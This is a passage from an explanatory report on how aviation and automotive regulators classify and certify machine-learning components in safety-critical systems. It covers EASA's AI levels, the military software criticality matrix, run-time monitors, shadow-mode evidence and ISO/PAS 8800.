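| 3A, safeguarded | System | System | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one drone's flight |
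| 3B, non-supervised | System | System | Nothing | A delivery drone that nobody watches |

The difference between 1A and 1B is whether the system helps the user choose. A display showing that the aircraft is left of the approach path is 1A. If the display also recommends abandoning the landing, it is 1B, even though it offers only one suggestion.

Level 2A starts when the system carries out actions itself, such as setting up the aircraft for landing after the pilot has made the decision. EASA's text is ambiguous at this boundary. One passage reserves action at Level 1 for the user, but a note says a Level 1 system may act automatically without affecting its classification. If the system tunes the radio as soon as the pilot accepts a frequency, a developer could argue for either level. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher one.

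At level 2A the user can cross-check every decision, while at level 2B the system makes some decisions relatively independently. For example, a virtual co-pilot might take over the radio while the pilot deals with a failed engine, then hand it back. Both must have the same picture of the situation and be able to renegotiate who does what. At level 3A the user can step in only where safety or security requires it.

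Level 0 is newer than the 2024 scale, which had no obvious place for the systems it covers. A September 2026 EASA paper for Asia-Pacific regulators describes it as automation that gathers and analyzes information with no direct user and no link to decision-making. The lamp identifier that Luettig and colleagues built is a likely candidate for Level 0, since it has no human user and only reports which lamp it has found.

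The proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to Level 3, where EASA expects the user to be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft, describes two replacements for a user who watches continuously: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the job of an attentive supervisor. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects the first approvals no earlier than 2035 for Levels 2 and 3A, and in 2050 for 3B.

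Under EASA's rules for applying the scale, the developer classifies the high-level task that the user shares with the system, rather than dividing it into small functions. For example, an automatic taxi system makes hundreds of steering corrections that nobody approves, but its level depends on the pilot's job, which is to oversee the taxiing. If a system has several functions, the highest level among them applies to the whole system.

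The level is also fixed during development. An autopilot can change modes in flight, but an AI level reflects the most the system can ever do. If a virtual co-pilot is designed to land the aircraft alone when the pilot collapses, it would seem to belong at Level 3 from the start under EASA's rule, even if it almost always operates as a 2B assistant.

### What a higher AI level adds

In the Chapter D table, each objective first applies at AI level 1A, 1B, 2A or 2B and continues to apply at the levels above, so a higher AI level can add objectives but never remove one. The assurance level still determines how strictly each objective applies.

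Most of the objectives added at a higher AI level concern the user. The objectives for data, training and testing establish how often the model is right, which doesn't depend on who acts on its output. The human factors part of the table has 44 objectives, about a third of the total. Ten of them (EXP-10 to EXP-19) cover what the system explains to its user, and the rest are the HF objectives.

If a landing system recommends going around, EXP-12 requires its explanation to let the pilot judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EXP-13 covers how detailed the explanation should be and EXP-15 covers when it should appear, because a pilot ten seconds from touchdown has little time to read. EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid. This may be the hardest of these requirements for a neural network to meet, because software can produce a plausible reason ("crosswind too strong") that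 had little to do with the network's output, and that reason could persuade the pilot to accept a bad recommendation.

The HF objectives cover a wider range of design work:

| Objectives | What the developer designs for |
|---|---|
| HF-01 to HF-03 | The system's picture of the situation, the user's picture, and a shared one |
| HF-04 to HF-09 | Cross-checks, better or alternative proposals, and changes in who does what |
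| HF-10 to HF-23 | Spoken language and gestures |
| HF-24 and HF-25 | Choosing and adapting the means of interaction |
| HF-26 to HF-30 | Preventing, tolerating and detecting user errors |
| HF-31 to HF-34 | Diagnosing failures, helping the user recover, and keeping logs |

Shared awareness (HF-03) and renegotiated tasks (HF-09) come almost directly from the definition of Level 2B, and would make little sense for a simple display. HF-07 reverses the usual direction of supervision, because the system should notice when the user is making a poor decision under time pressure, raise an alert and help. The interface also affects how many objectives apply. All fourteen from HF-10 to HF-23 depend on speech or gestures, so a virtual co-pilot with only a touchscreen would avoid them.

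A few of the ethics objectives also depend on the AI level. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller marks three of them as starting at Level 1 and three at Level 2. His slides also move over-reliance from ethics to human factors. That seems sensible, because a human factors team can put pilots in a simulator and count how many wrong recommendations they accept. The 2024 objective (ET-02) was for the system to bear "no risk" of creating over-reliance, which no developer could demonstrate.

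Higher levels also mean more work for the regulator. EASA expected its certification rules to need no changes for Levels 1A to 2A. For Level 2B, it expected new guidance, possible changes to the certification specifications, and revised rules on crew and operating procedures. It considered accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2, because the user keeps oversight, but left the question open for Level 3.

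### Low authority can still be critical

EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality, and notes that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. For example, a network might use cameras and motion sensors to draw an artificial horizon, the display that shows a pilot in cloud whether the wings are level. This system is Level 1A because it only presents information, and the pilot makes every decision and moves every control.

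A pilot in cloud can't see the real horizon. If the display drifts by a few degrees, the pilot will bank the aircraft to match it, and may lose control before anything looks wrong. That failure could be catastrophic, so the display would need DAL A, a level EASA doesn't yet accept for machine learning. The lamp identifier is a more extreme case, because it gets DAL A in emergency lighting although it probably sits at Level 0.

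High autonomy with low criticality is just as possible. A model that dims the cabin lights at night without supervision has as much authority over its task as a Level 3B system can have, but its errors would only annoy some passengers.

EASA was right to say "rather," because the two scales overlap. An aviation severity class already reflects how well the crew can cope with a failure. A bad approach path may be classed as Major if the pilot will notice and correct it, but as Hazardous if no pilot is watching. Moving a function from Level 1 to Level 3 will therefore often raise its DAL as well, if the safety assessors are realistic about what the pilot will notice and correct.

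If they aren't, the AI level will do little to correct the mistake. At DAL D, a 2B system needs more human factors evidence than a 1A system, but nearly the same evidence about its network.

### In cars, the driver is part of the rating

The SAE J3016 standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). ISO 26262 does not use these levels to assign an ASIL. Automation affects the ASIL mainly through the controllability rating.

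The table applies this to a sudden steering fault at highway speed, with the highest ratings for severity (S3) and exposure (E4). The controllability ratings are plausible values, and an engineer would need evidence for each one.

| J3016 level | The person's role | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, attentive driver | Supervises and corrects | C1 | B |
| 2, inattentive driver | Should be supervising | C3 | D |
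| 3 | May look away, but must take over on request | C3 | D |
| 4 or 5 | Does not need to drive | C3 | D |

Controllability is at its worst once nobody can be relied on to react in time, so further automation cannot raise the grade. A Level 3 car whose driver is reading and a taxi with no steering wheel both get ASIL D for this hazard. The taxi is harder to develop because it has to reach a safe stop by itself after every fault, but the grade doesn't reflect that difference.

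Automation makes more difference to lesser hazards. A frequent fault that could cause only light injuries (S1, E4) is rated QM if an attentive driver can control it (C1), but ASIL B if there is no driver. Removing people from the vehicle can also lower the grade, since an empty delivery vehicle has no occupants to injure if it hits a wall.

An advantage of this approach is that engineers count the driver only once, as part of the risk, but the grade depends heavily on one judgment about human attention. In the lane-centering assessment by Becker and colleagues, that judgment alone made the difference between ASIL D and ASIL B.

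### The military matrix

The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), combines control and severity directly. As LDRA quotes it, the standard's rationale is that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware, so they should consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware.

For each identified hazard, engineers choose one of five software control categories and combine it with the hazard's severity to find a software criticality index, from 1 (the strictest) to 5. The matrix below comes from slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, with short descriptions of the categories added.

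| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned chance to detect and prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that requires immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
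| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant protection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing and supplies no data relevant to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing required. Suppose a robotic arm moves crates in a supply depot and could crush a worker's hand. That injury could cause a permanent partial disability, which counts as Critical. A separate light barrier stops the arm if anyone reaches in, so the control category is semi-autonomous. The table cell for Critical and semi-autonomous gives an index of 2. According to NDIA, the developer must then analyze the requirements, architecture and design, and do in-depth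 safety testing.

Without the light barrier, the arm would be autonomous and the index would be 1, so the developer would also have to analyze the code. Skipping that analysis could save months of work on conventional software, but it matters less for a neural network, because little about the network's behavior can be learned from its code.

If the team does not complete the tasks for the index, it must assign a risk level to the hazard, according to NDIA's summary of the steps. For an index of 1, that level is high, and someone with the authority to accept a high risk must accept it.

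In the Catastrophic column of the matrix, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get an index of 1. So if people could die, a safeguard that has time to intervene doesn't reduce the assurance work required. To reduce it, the developer has to ensure that the software cannot complete the dangerous command alone.

The military categories also treat displays differently from EASA's levels, because they depend on whether anything could still prevent the harm rather than on who formally decides. The artificial horizon is at the bottom of EASA's scale for systems with a user, since the pilot makes every decision. Under MIL-STD-882E it would arguably be semi-autonomous, because the pilot must act on it at once, with no time to question it. If the hazard were catastrophic, its index would be 1, the same as for software that flies the aircraft alone.

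The standard predates most current uses of machine learning. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists a September 2023 revision as the current version, and NDIA slides describe a working group's plan for a successor, MIL-STD-882F. AcqNotes, a guide to US defense purchasing, includes hazards from AI and autonomous weapons among those that developers must assess under the existing process. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents a version for AI-enabled software that the Army's aviation and missile safety office has been working on.

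### A class for the technology itself

None of these scales distinguishes a small decision tree from a large neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, adds a class for how well engineers can analyze the technology:

| Class | Can engineers assure it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | A decision tree with 20 branches that a reviewer can read |
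| II | Not with existing standards alone, but additional methods can fill the gap | A fixed neural network with a narrow task and a well-defined ODD |
| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | A model that keeps learning in service, with no limits on how it changes |

The report combines this class with a usage level, which is closer to autonomy. At levels A1 and A2 the AI is part of a safety-related system, but only at A1 can it make decisions automatically. B1 and B2 cover AI that developers use only as a development tool. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly, and at D the designers have separated it well enough that it has no influence.

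The additional class is useful because components with the same severity and authority can differ greatly in what anyone can prove about them. An engineer could test every branch of the decision tree in an afternoon, while the neural network needs the bounds and robustness tests that EASA describes. EASA makes a similar but cruder distinction when it limits unsupervised learning to DAL D.

A class can also go out of date, because it depends on the methods available. A network could move from class III to class II when someone publishes a better verification technique, even if the network and its use stay the same. The report's successor, ISO/IEC 22440, is in draft.

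### One scale or two?

The main argument for a combined grade is that control and severity interact. A component with full autonomy over something harmless needs little evidence, and so does one with minor influence over something dangerous if other safeguards are strong. A matrix expresses this in one lookup. It also prevents a developer from presenting only the better-sounding of two grades.

But a combined grade discards information that the developer needs. In the military matrix, autonomous software with a Marginal hazard and influential software with a Catastrophic one both get an index of 3. The first might be a pump controller that could cause a minor injury, and the second a map that a crew consults before choosing where to fire. The pump controller needs tests of how it behaves when left alone, while for the map it is most important to find out how tired people read it. EASA's two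 scales would lead to different objectives for the two systems.

With separate scales, a developer can count the same human twice. In the landing aid example, the safety assessor rates a wrong approach path as Major because the pilot will notice it. The developer then classifies the system as Level 1A, which has the fewest human factors objectives, because the pilot makes the decisions. Relying on the pilot has then reduced the evidence required about both the network and the pilot.

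Keeping the scales separate still seems better, provided someone closes this loophole. One way would be to rate the severity twice, with and without the pilot's intervention. If the two ratings differ, the developer would have to show, at any AI level, that pilots do intervene. The FAA already asks for similar evidence about how crews respond to warnings from conventional systems.

### How much credit does a supervisor deserve?

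The benefit of a supervisor depends on which errors that person catches. O'Brien's formula for the failure rate of a model extends naturally to this case. If d(x) is the share of errors that the supervisor catches in context x, the rate of errors that get through is:

λ_missed = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x) · (1 − d(x))

In the earlier example, a model misreads one image in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog, with fog in 5% of operation. That gives about six errors in 10,000 images. Suppose that pilots catch 99% of the errors in clear air, where they can see the runway, but only 20% in fog. About four of the six errors then get through, so supervision removes only a third of them, because most errors occur in fog, when pilots can't see the runway either. Averaging the pilots' catch rates over all operation gives 95%, which would mean a system 20 times safer, but that average applies only if errors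 are equally common in clear air and fog.

The percentages are invented, but any supervisor who relies on the same information as the machine will tend to miss the same errors. Over-reliance can make this worse by lowering d(x) over time. A pilot who has seen 500 correct recommendations has less reason to check the next one, so a more accurate model may make its supervisor less attentive.

EASA acknowledged in 2026 that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to recover. An AI tool that a company uses in its own work may not need qualification if someone actually verifies its outputs, fully and independently. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

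The same test would suit oversight in the cockpit. Developers would get credit for a pilot who has an independent source of information, enough time to use it, and a measured record of catching errors in a simulator, but not for an override button alone. Delegated oversight at Level 3 is easier to measure, because engineers can feed a monitoring system thousands of known errors and count how many it catches. They would still have to show that it doesn't miss the same errors as the model it monitors.

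Pilots' organizations object to the upper part of the scale on principle. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-making authority. It cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position of ECA and the international pilots' federation IFALPA, states that an AI system should present options and never a fixed outcome, show how it selected them and how confident it is, and leave the pilot to choose one and start any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

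These conditions would allow Levels 1A and 1B and part of 2A, and rule out 2B and above. A system that sets up the aircraft for landing after the pilot chooses to land would be acceptable, but one that decides for itself at decision height whether to continue would not, even though EASA gives both as examples of Level 2A.

ECA and IFALPA object partly on grounds of liability. They argue that if a pilot and a machine share a decision, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result, and people may act to protect themselves instead of seeking the best outcome. A captain who doubts a recommendation to divert might follow it anyway, because an accident after overruling the machine would be harder to defend. EASA's view that accountability is unaffected at Level 2 depends on the user having full oversight. The pilots' argument is strongest at Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority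 but remains accountable for the operation.

ECA and IFALPA's argument about over-reliance is less decisive. They warn that pilots who depend too much on assistance may neglect their own senses, but this can happen at Level 1B as easily as at 2A. A pilot who always picks the first option on the list keeps formal authority but gives up most of the judgment. The position paper gives no measurements of how often this happens, and ECA and IFALPA have a professional interest in keeping pilots in command. Banning machine authority would establish who is responsible, but it would not ensure that pilots pay attention.

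The dispute matters most in practice where the machine would replace a second pilot. EASA's example of a 2B system is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the pilot as an irreplaceable, independent decision-maker. A working paper submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, argues that automation can support two pilots but can't make up for the absence of one. It cites risks that EASA's own assessment also identified, including workload, fatigue and incapacitation. Incapacitation is the hardest of these for the AI levels to address, because the 2B classification is justified by the pilot's oversight, which an incapacitated pilot can't provide.

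## Why are the highest levels closed to machine learning, and what could open them?

Under EASA's current guidance, a developer cannot get approval for a neural network in a function whose failure could be Hazardous or Catastrophic, however good the evidence. EASA set this limit in the second issue of its concept paper and described it as initial. The limit is lower for unsupervised learning.

| Scale | Accepted with supervised learning | Accepted with unsupervised learning | Not accepted |
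|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (IDAL) | C, D | D | A, B |
| Ground (SWAL) | 3, 4 | 4 | 1, 2 |
| Ground (AL) | 4, 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

The limit covers every item in the AI/ML constituent, including the conventional software before and after the model. Read literally, the limit would exclude a constituent with a DAL C network if the filter on the network's output needed DAL B.

EASA says the highest levels are closed because there is little operating experience with the models or the guidance, and because some of the hardest objectives at those levels have no accepted means of compliance yet. A network could fly for years without EASA learning whether the guidance's objectives catch the errors that matter. To learn that, EASA needs a record of many components that developers built under those objectives and put into service. That record is short at best, since in 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues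 still expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

Neither reason explains why EASA accepts DAL C but excludes SWAL 2 and AL 3, which have the same objectives as DAL C. If a means of compliance is missing for SWAL 2 and AL 3, it should also be missing for DAL C, and EASA does not claim to have more experience with aircraft than with ground systems.

EASA also forbids reducing the level of any item inside the constituent, so a developer can't bring a DAL B function under the limit by surrounding its network with safeguards. EASA says it will revisit the limitation when it has more experience with machine learning.

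### The rules since 2024

EASA is turning the concept paper, which is not law, into rules. The *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* describes the work, which builds on the paper's second issue and responds to the EU AI Act. EASA has to write a general framework for trustworthy AI, then set out acceptable ways of complying with it, and then adapt the existing rules for each part of aviation. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from airworthiness to ground handling.

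EASA published the general framework on November 10, 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The proposal would make the ceiling part of the rules. EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems at first.

A second proposal is supposed to connect this framework to the existing aviation rules. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no such proposal at the end of May 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working to apply the framework to individual domains. For now, EASA handles applications through special conditions and certification review items, which set the terms for a single project.

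The third issue of the concept paper is also unfinished. EASA released the draft on June 3, 2026 and took comments until August 12, and on December 5 it still listed the paper on its website as "Proposed Issue 3." EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its present AI roadmap. Waller dates the roadmap's current phase to 2024–2027, so a ceiling that remains in the third issue could last several more years.

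The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by December 31, 2025. The committee released the draft for comment that August, and the target moved to June 2026. ELISA (2026), workshop slides from an open-source project on safety-critical software, gave the end of 2026. By October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. The companion report on use cases has been delayed further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. That delay matters because EASA has said the standard must reflect practice across multiple use cases.

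Because of the delay, EASA had to publish NPA 2025-07 without the standard. But publishing the standard would not open the top levels to machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for DAL A or B.

### No learning in operation

EASA also doesn't allow a certified system to keep learning while it operates, at any assurance level. It told Halldale that training should happen offline, and that developers should introduce each new version of the model through a controlled and documented change. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will go to models that stay fixed after deployment.

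EASA asks for test results, stability checks and generalization bounds, all of which describe one particular set of weights. If each of 200 aircraft adjusted its model's weights after every landing, the fleet would soon have 200 different models, and the original tests would not apply to any of them. Investigators might not be able to reconstruct the model that was running at the time of an accident.

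Mistakes take longer to correct when the model doesn't learn in service. If a fleet starts flying to airports with unfamiliar runway markings, the model will keep making the same mistakes until the developer has collected images, retrained it, repeated the tests and installed the update. In-service monitoring shortens the first step by alerting the developer that something has changed.

The ban does not rule out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A developer can let a model practice in a simulator for a million flights, freeze it, and then test the frozen version like any other model. EUROCAE plans a report for June 2027 on what ED-324 would need to cover the technique.

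### Surrounding the model with conventional software

The most direct way to use an unreliable component safely is to keep its errors from affecting the aircraft. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A simple conventional program, the monitor, checks the model's output against fixed safety limits. If the output crosses a limit, a switch hands control to a conventional backup, which may be less efficient but is predictable.

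Suppose a network chooses descent paths that save fuel. The monitor checks each path for terrain clearance, speed and bank angle, and the backup flies a standard descent. Engineers can write the monitor, switch and backup as ordinary software and assure them at DAL B with established methods. The safety argument then depends much less on understanding the network.

How much less can be estimated. Let λ be the rate at which the model produces a dangerous output, m the chance that the monitor misses it, q the chance that the backup fails when needed, and f the rate of false alarms. If the system cannot switch back after an alarm, the rate of dangerous outcomes is:

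λ·m + λ·(1 − m)·q + f·q

If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one such error in 10,000, missed errors occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the target for a Hazardous failure condition. If the backup fails once in 100,000 uses, its failures after detected errors add only 10⁻⁸. But if the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten hours, backup failures after false alarms add 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. Most of the risk then comes from replacing a model that was working properly. With one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the total falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

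The calculation treats m as a constant. This is optimistic if the monitor uses the same camera as the network, because the monitor will then tend to miss the same errors, as a human supervisor would.

Run-time assurance suits some tasks much better than others. The limits for a descent path are easy to write down, but no short conventional program can reliably check whether a patch of gray in an image is a runway, which is why designers use a network for that task. A designer can compare the network's answer with satellite positioning, but then the aircraft needs both to agree before it can land, and the network can no longer help when the satellite signal is lost.

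The backup also needs time to work. In cruise, a pilot who loses an altitude recommendation has many minutes to choose another. An aircraft on approach typically descends three or four meters per second, so from a height of 50 meters, the monitor, the switch and the pilot have about 15 seconds in total before touchdown.

Aviation could adopt this design and keep its levels. For a Hazardous function, the monitor and backup would get DAL B and sit outside the AI/ML constituent, while the network inside would get DAL C. Luettig and colleagues did something similar when they added redundant and dissimilar parts to the DAL A version of their lamp identifier. The rule against level reduction blocks this design today, more than the ceiling itself does. EASA could relax that rule and still refuse every network that needs DAL B on its own. For tasks with limits that a conventional program can check,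 this looks like the smallest change that would open a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods that people are exploring as possible means of compliance, but there is no agreed credit for using them.

### Gathering experience in shadow mode

A developer can address the lack of operating experience by running the system in shadow mode. The system runs on real flights and records its outputs, but neither the crew nor the aircraft uses them. Engineers later compare the recorded outputs with what happened. According to mefby's essay, the draft third issue allows for such "shadow operations" as a source of real-world data.

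The comparison takes little extra work for a landing aid. Once the aircraft has touched down, its recorded track shows where the runway was, and any image from the approach can be checked against it. A system that detects other aircraft is harder to score, because if both the network and the pilots miss a glider, the recording will contain no sign of an error.

Shadow mode can produce a lot of data, but the top levels require more. If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent hours, its error rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. The table applies this bound to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, assuming that a model error alone would cause the failure condition.

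| Failure condition | Target per hour | Error-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (DAL C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous (DAL B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic (DAL A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

At DAL C, shadow mode can support the target directly, and a manufacturer could collect enough hours within a season. Collecting enough takes most of an aircraft program's life at DAL B and is infeasible at DAL A. The ban on learning in operation helps because hours only add up if the model stays the same. A manufacturer that retrains its network every year would never reach ten years of experience with one version, although it could argue that some of the evidence carries over.

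Adding a monitor lowers the reliability required of the model, but the monitor's effectiveness must also be shown. If the monitor and backup together stop 99.9% of dangerous errors, the model only has to achieve 10⁻⁴ per hour, which the fleet can show in four days. By the same statistics, showing the 99.9% takes about 3,000 model errors with none getting through. A model that errs once in 10,000 hours needs 30 million hours to make that many errors, the same number of hours that would be needed without a monitor.

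Engineers can either provoke errors in a simulator, provided that the simulated errors resemble real ones, or use a monitor simple enough that they can determine which errors it stops by analysis instead of by counting. The second approach is far more convincing, and it again favors tasks like the descent path over tasks like finding a runway.

Shadow mode also can't show whether pilots would follow bad recommendations, because pilots never see them. And if the system will eventually steer, its actions will change what its camera records next, which can't be tested while someone else is flying. The FAA's gradual approach has an advantage in gathering this kind of evidence. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the agency wants to start with DAL D advice to pilots and to use experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as test beds, where people use the system but fewer of them are at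 risk.

Experience gained this way does not automatically apply to other components. A manufacturer can learn a lot from a runway marker at DAL D about how the same network would behave in a more critical landing aid, if the two share an operational design domain. A thousand trouble-free cruise altitude recommenders would provide very little evidence about the landing aid. But they would help show whether components approved under the guidance behave as their developers predicted, which is the kind of experience EASA says it lacks.

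### Better verification

Finding the missing means of compliance is a research problem that more flying won't solve. EASA expects to fill the gaps through research projects, certification projects and industry standards. The main research project, MLEAP, studied generalization, data completeness and robustness. Researchers are also studying formal proofs and automatic generation of test data. Progress has been uneven. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes autonomous flight control and collision avoidance as promising but still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

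The difficulty depends heavily on what the network does. Some networks are surrogate models, which imitate an existing calculation that is too slow or too large to run on board. EASA's table has two objectives specific to these models. The developer records how accurate the original model is (SU-01) and identifies the extra uncertainty that the imitation introduces (SU-02). The collision avoidance networks that compress a table of precalculated advice are surrogate models, as is the Collins altitude recommender.

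Unlike a runway detector, a surrogate has a correct answer for every input. If the original table has five inputs with 40 values each, it has about 102 million entries. A computer that checks 10,000 entries per second can compare the network with all of them in under three hours. Between the entries, engineers can try to prove that the network's output stays within a tolerance. Formal methods currently work only in a small neighborhood around each input. Enough neighborhoods may cover the whole space when there are five inputs, but they will never cover the space of possible camera images of 512 by 512 pixels.

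This makes surrogates with few inputs the most plausible candidates for DAL B. Any mistakes in the original table would remain, but engineers know how to assure a table. EASA already sets different ceilings for supervised and unsupervised learning, but it applies the same supervised ceiling to a network with five inputs and one with more than 700,000. It could set a separate ceiling for networks that a developer can compare with a trusted reference over their whole input space.

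EASA observes that aviation's high safety standards push some applicants away from machine learning and toward knowledge-based AI, where software reasons from facts and rules that experts wrote down. EASA's draft third issue extends the guidance to such systems. They differ from ordinary programs because a reasoning engine can combine the rules in ways that nobody listed, but a reviewer can at least read each rule. For a task like diagnosing an engine fault from a dozen warnings, they may be a better way to reach a high level than a neural network. They are not much help for recognizing objects in images, because nobody has managed to write down the rules.

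### Credit for accidents prevented

A more controversial route would lower the required level instead of changing the evidence. According to mefby, EASA's draft third issue would allow a one-level reduction for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA governance board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set floor. These terms are uncertain because they come from a blog essay's account of a draft. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA says some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but it mentions no reduction and insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations."

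The argument for such a reduction starts from the fact that an assurance level reflects the harm a system could do if it failed but does not account for the harm it prevents when it works. Suppose small aircraft have ten landing accidents per million landings, and a camera-based aid would prevent four and cause one. Using it would avoid a net three accidents. If the cost of DAL B evidence keeps the product off the market, or a ceiling excludes it, those three accidents continue to happen, and the certification process does not count them.

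Against this, the benefit depends on a number that the assurance work is supposed to establish. If a is the accident rate without the system, p the share of accidents it prevents and h the rate of accidents it causes, then:

Net benefit = a·p − h

Accident records give a good estimate of a. Simulator trials can give a reasonable estimate of p, because they reproduce the kinds of accidents that have already happened. Accidents caused by the system itself are new, so there are no records from which to estimate h, and the evidence that h is small has to come from learning assurance and testing. If h is five per million instead of one, the aid makes landing more dangerous. Granting a lower level because h is small, and then asking for less evidence about h, is close to circular.

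Direct measurement could break the circle, but a developer would need about 750,000 landings with no accident caused by the aid to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than four per million. That would establish only that the aid does more good than harm. After 100,000 such landings, the data would still be compatible with 30 accidents per million.

The benefit can also shrink after approval. If better training halves the accident rate, the aid prevents two accidents instead of four but still causes one. Pilots who trust the aid may attempt approaches they would once have refused. The right comparison may also be with a conventional warning system that delivers most of the benefit at an assurance level its developer can meet. EASA's September paper partly reflects this point by mentioning safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

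Pilots are likely to resist. Commenting on NPA 2025-07, the European Cockpit Association told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that the label "AI" does not make a lower level of control possible or necessary. That objection has less force if conventional systems can earn the same credit, since they can prevent accidents too. A reduction reserved for AI would be hard to defend, because saving a life is worth the same whichever technology does it.

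The effect would depend on a system's starting level. For conventional software, the step from DAL C to D removes far more objectives than the step from B to C, but for a neural network the step from B to C could matter more. If EASA kept its present ceiling and applied it after the reduction, machine learning would become eligible for functions whose failure is Hazardous. Daedalean's landing system, as EASA assessed it, is now excluded but would be permitted without any new evidence about its network.

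A reduction would be easier to justify if it were provisional. EASA could require a pessimistic estimate of h from the applicant, grant the lower level for a limited fleet, and withdraw it if service data showed more harm than the applicant had predicted. SA-03 already requires developers to set thresholds for checking their design assumptions in service, and the same thresholds could trigger the withdrawal.

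## How does ISO/PAS 8800 use automotive integrity levels?

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers any AI method and any vehicle function. It sets no ceiling like EASA's, so a developer may put a neural network in a function graded ASIL D if they can justify it. But it also has no equivalent of EASA's table, so it doesn't list the evidence an ASIL D network needs. The ASIL still matters, mostly through the other standards that apply to the same car.

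### Faults, weak performance and AI errors

A car's camera system may miss a stop sign because a memory fault corrupted the image or because the code that resizes it has a bug. ISO 26262 covers both causes because in each case something is broken.

It is also possible that everything worked as designed but the system couldn't pick out the sign against the glare of a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under "safety of the intended functionality," or SOTIF. In the standard's terms, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun that exposes it is a triggering condition.

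ISO/PAS 8800 also covers why the network was weak in low sun. Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (2025), list three kinds of cause: the data, the design of the model, and the requirements. The training set may have had few images with glare, the developer may have chosen a poor architecture, or the requirements may have left out glare.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies, without replacing either standard. Sometimes only one of the two older standards is relevant. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, but ISO 21448 doesn't, because it is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings.

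*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI models and to the AI system that contains them. But a conventional program that prepares the model's input stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system.

ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis, so it can't be used to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The ASIL has to come from a hazard analysis of the vehicle.

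### How an ASIL reaches a neural network

A safety requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it is derived from, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes. If engineers allocate that requirement to a neural network, the network inherits the same ASIL.

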